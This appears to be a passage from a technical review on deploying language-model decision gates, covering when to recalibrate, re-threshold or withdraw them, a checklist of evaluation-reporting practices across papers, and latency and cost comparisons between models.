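The labelled sample shows which part of the gate needs repair:

| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The probabilities are too high or too low, but right answers still rank above wrong ones | Recalibrate, then choose the threshold again |
| The probabilities are still right, but misses now cost more or reviewers have less time | Choose a new threshold |
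| Many cases fit no label, or the people labelling them disagree about what a definition covers | Rewrite the labels, relabel the affected cases and repeat the tests |
| Wrong answers get probabilities as high as right ones, or errors exceed the limit set in advance | Withdraw the gate |

When a team withdraws a gate, the gate stops acting and the program returns to the earlier process or sends cases to people. The team can withdraw it for just one group of cases if the problem affects only that group and the program can recognize it. The gate can keep running in shadow mode, which gives the team new cases for finding the cause of the problem. Someone on duty should be able to withdraw the gate immediately, without waiting for a software release.

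### What to put in a test report

Tang and Zheng turned the weaknesses they found in 28 early papers into a 14-item checklist. They scored the 27 papers that evaluate a model on nine of the items. The denominators in the table vary because some items apply only to certain papers and because Tang and Zheng left out papers they could not score clearly.

| Item | Papers that included it |
|---|---|
| A label-likelihood baseline, preferably on the same base model | 5 of 26 |
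| A cascade that starts with a cheap language model, if the gate escalates to another model | 1 of 5 |
| A classifier trained for the task, if there are enough labels | 7 of 13 |
| The spread of scores between models, which shows whether the test was too easy | not scored |
| Results for individual decisions when requests are repeated, reordered or reworded | 17 of 26 |
| A test with swapped or neutral option names | 1 of 27 |
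| Where the cases and labels come from, and whether a public test is older than the model | not scored |
| The exact model version and the date of the test | not scored |
| Confidence intervals or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
| Any choices made after seeing the test results | not scored |
| Calibration, if the program uses the probabilities | 13 of 17 |
| Accuracy among the most confident answers, for each task | not scored |
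| Thresholds fixed in advance or chosen on separate cases | 7 of 7 |
| Response time with and without caching | 3 of 20 |

The perfect result for thresholds is weaker than it looks because it excludes three papers that gave too little detail to score. The weakest result is for option names, which only one paper tested. In that paper, swapping "yes" and "no" reversed about a third of Jev's decisions. In at least seven papers, researchers made choices after seeing results. In one of these, repeated changes to the input raised the main score, a correlation for video quality, from 0.576 to 0.797. A reader who saw only the final score would overestimate performance on new videos.

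Caching can change the comparison between models because a program that has stored an answer doesn't need to call the model again. In a study of network services, Jev's median decision time was 16% to 27% lower than that of a DeepSeek language model. Once the program cached repeated requests, the difference in medians fell below one millisecond. A report should therefore give the median times with and without caching, the share of requests that repeat, and the place where the test ran. According to Goldstuck's *Decision engines are the next big hype*, most studies in the review measured a median of 0.15 to 0.45 seconds for Jev, while Cloudflare, which sells a competing model, measured about 0.524 seconds.

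The cost also depends on the workload. One research group found Jev about 70% cheaper than DeepSeek in one paper and 1.7 times as expensive per call in another. Idle time adds to the cost of a model on the team's own hardware. Abnormal found that running Kev-4B cost more than its own price estimate even without idle time, and email traffic adds idle time because it follows the working day.

Suppose a graphics card costs $1 an hour and can check 50 emails a second. At full load, checking a thousand emails costs about $0.006. If the card is busy only a quarter of the time, the cost rises to $0.022, slightly more than the $0.021 Jev would charge if each email were 500 tokens long. Abnormal also has to process European mail inside the European Union, so a company in its position needs either a hosted service there or spare hardware in every region where it operates.
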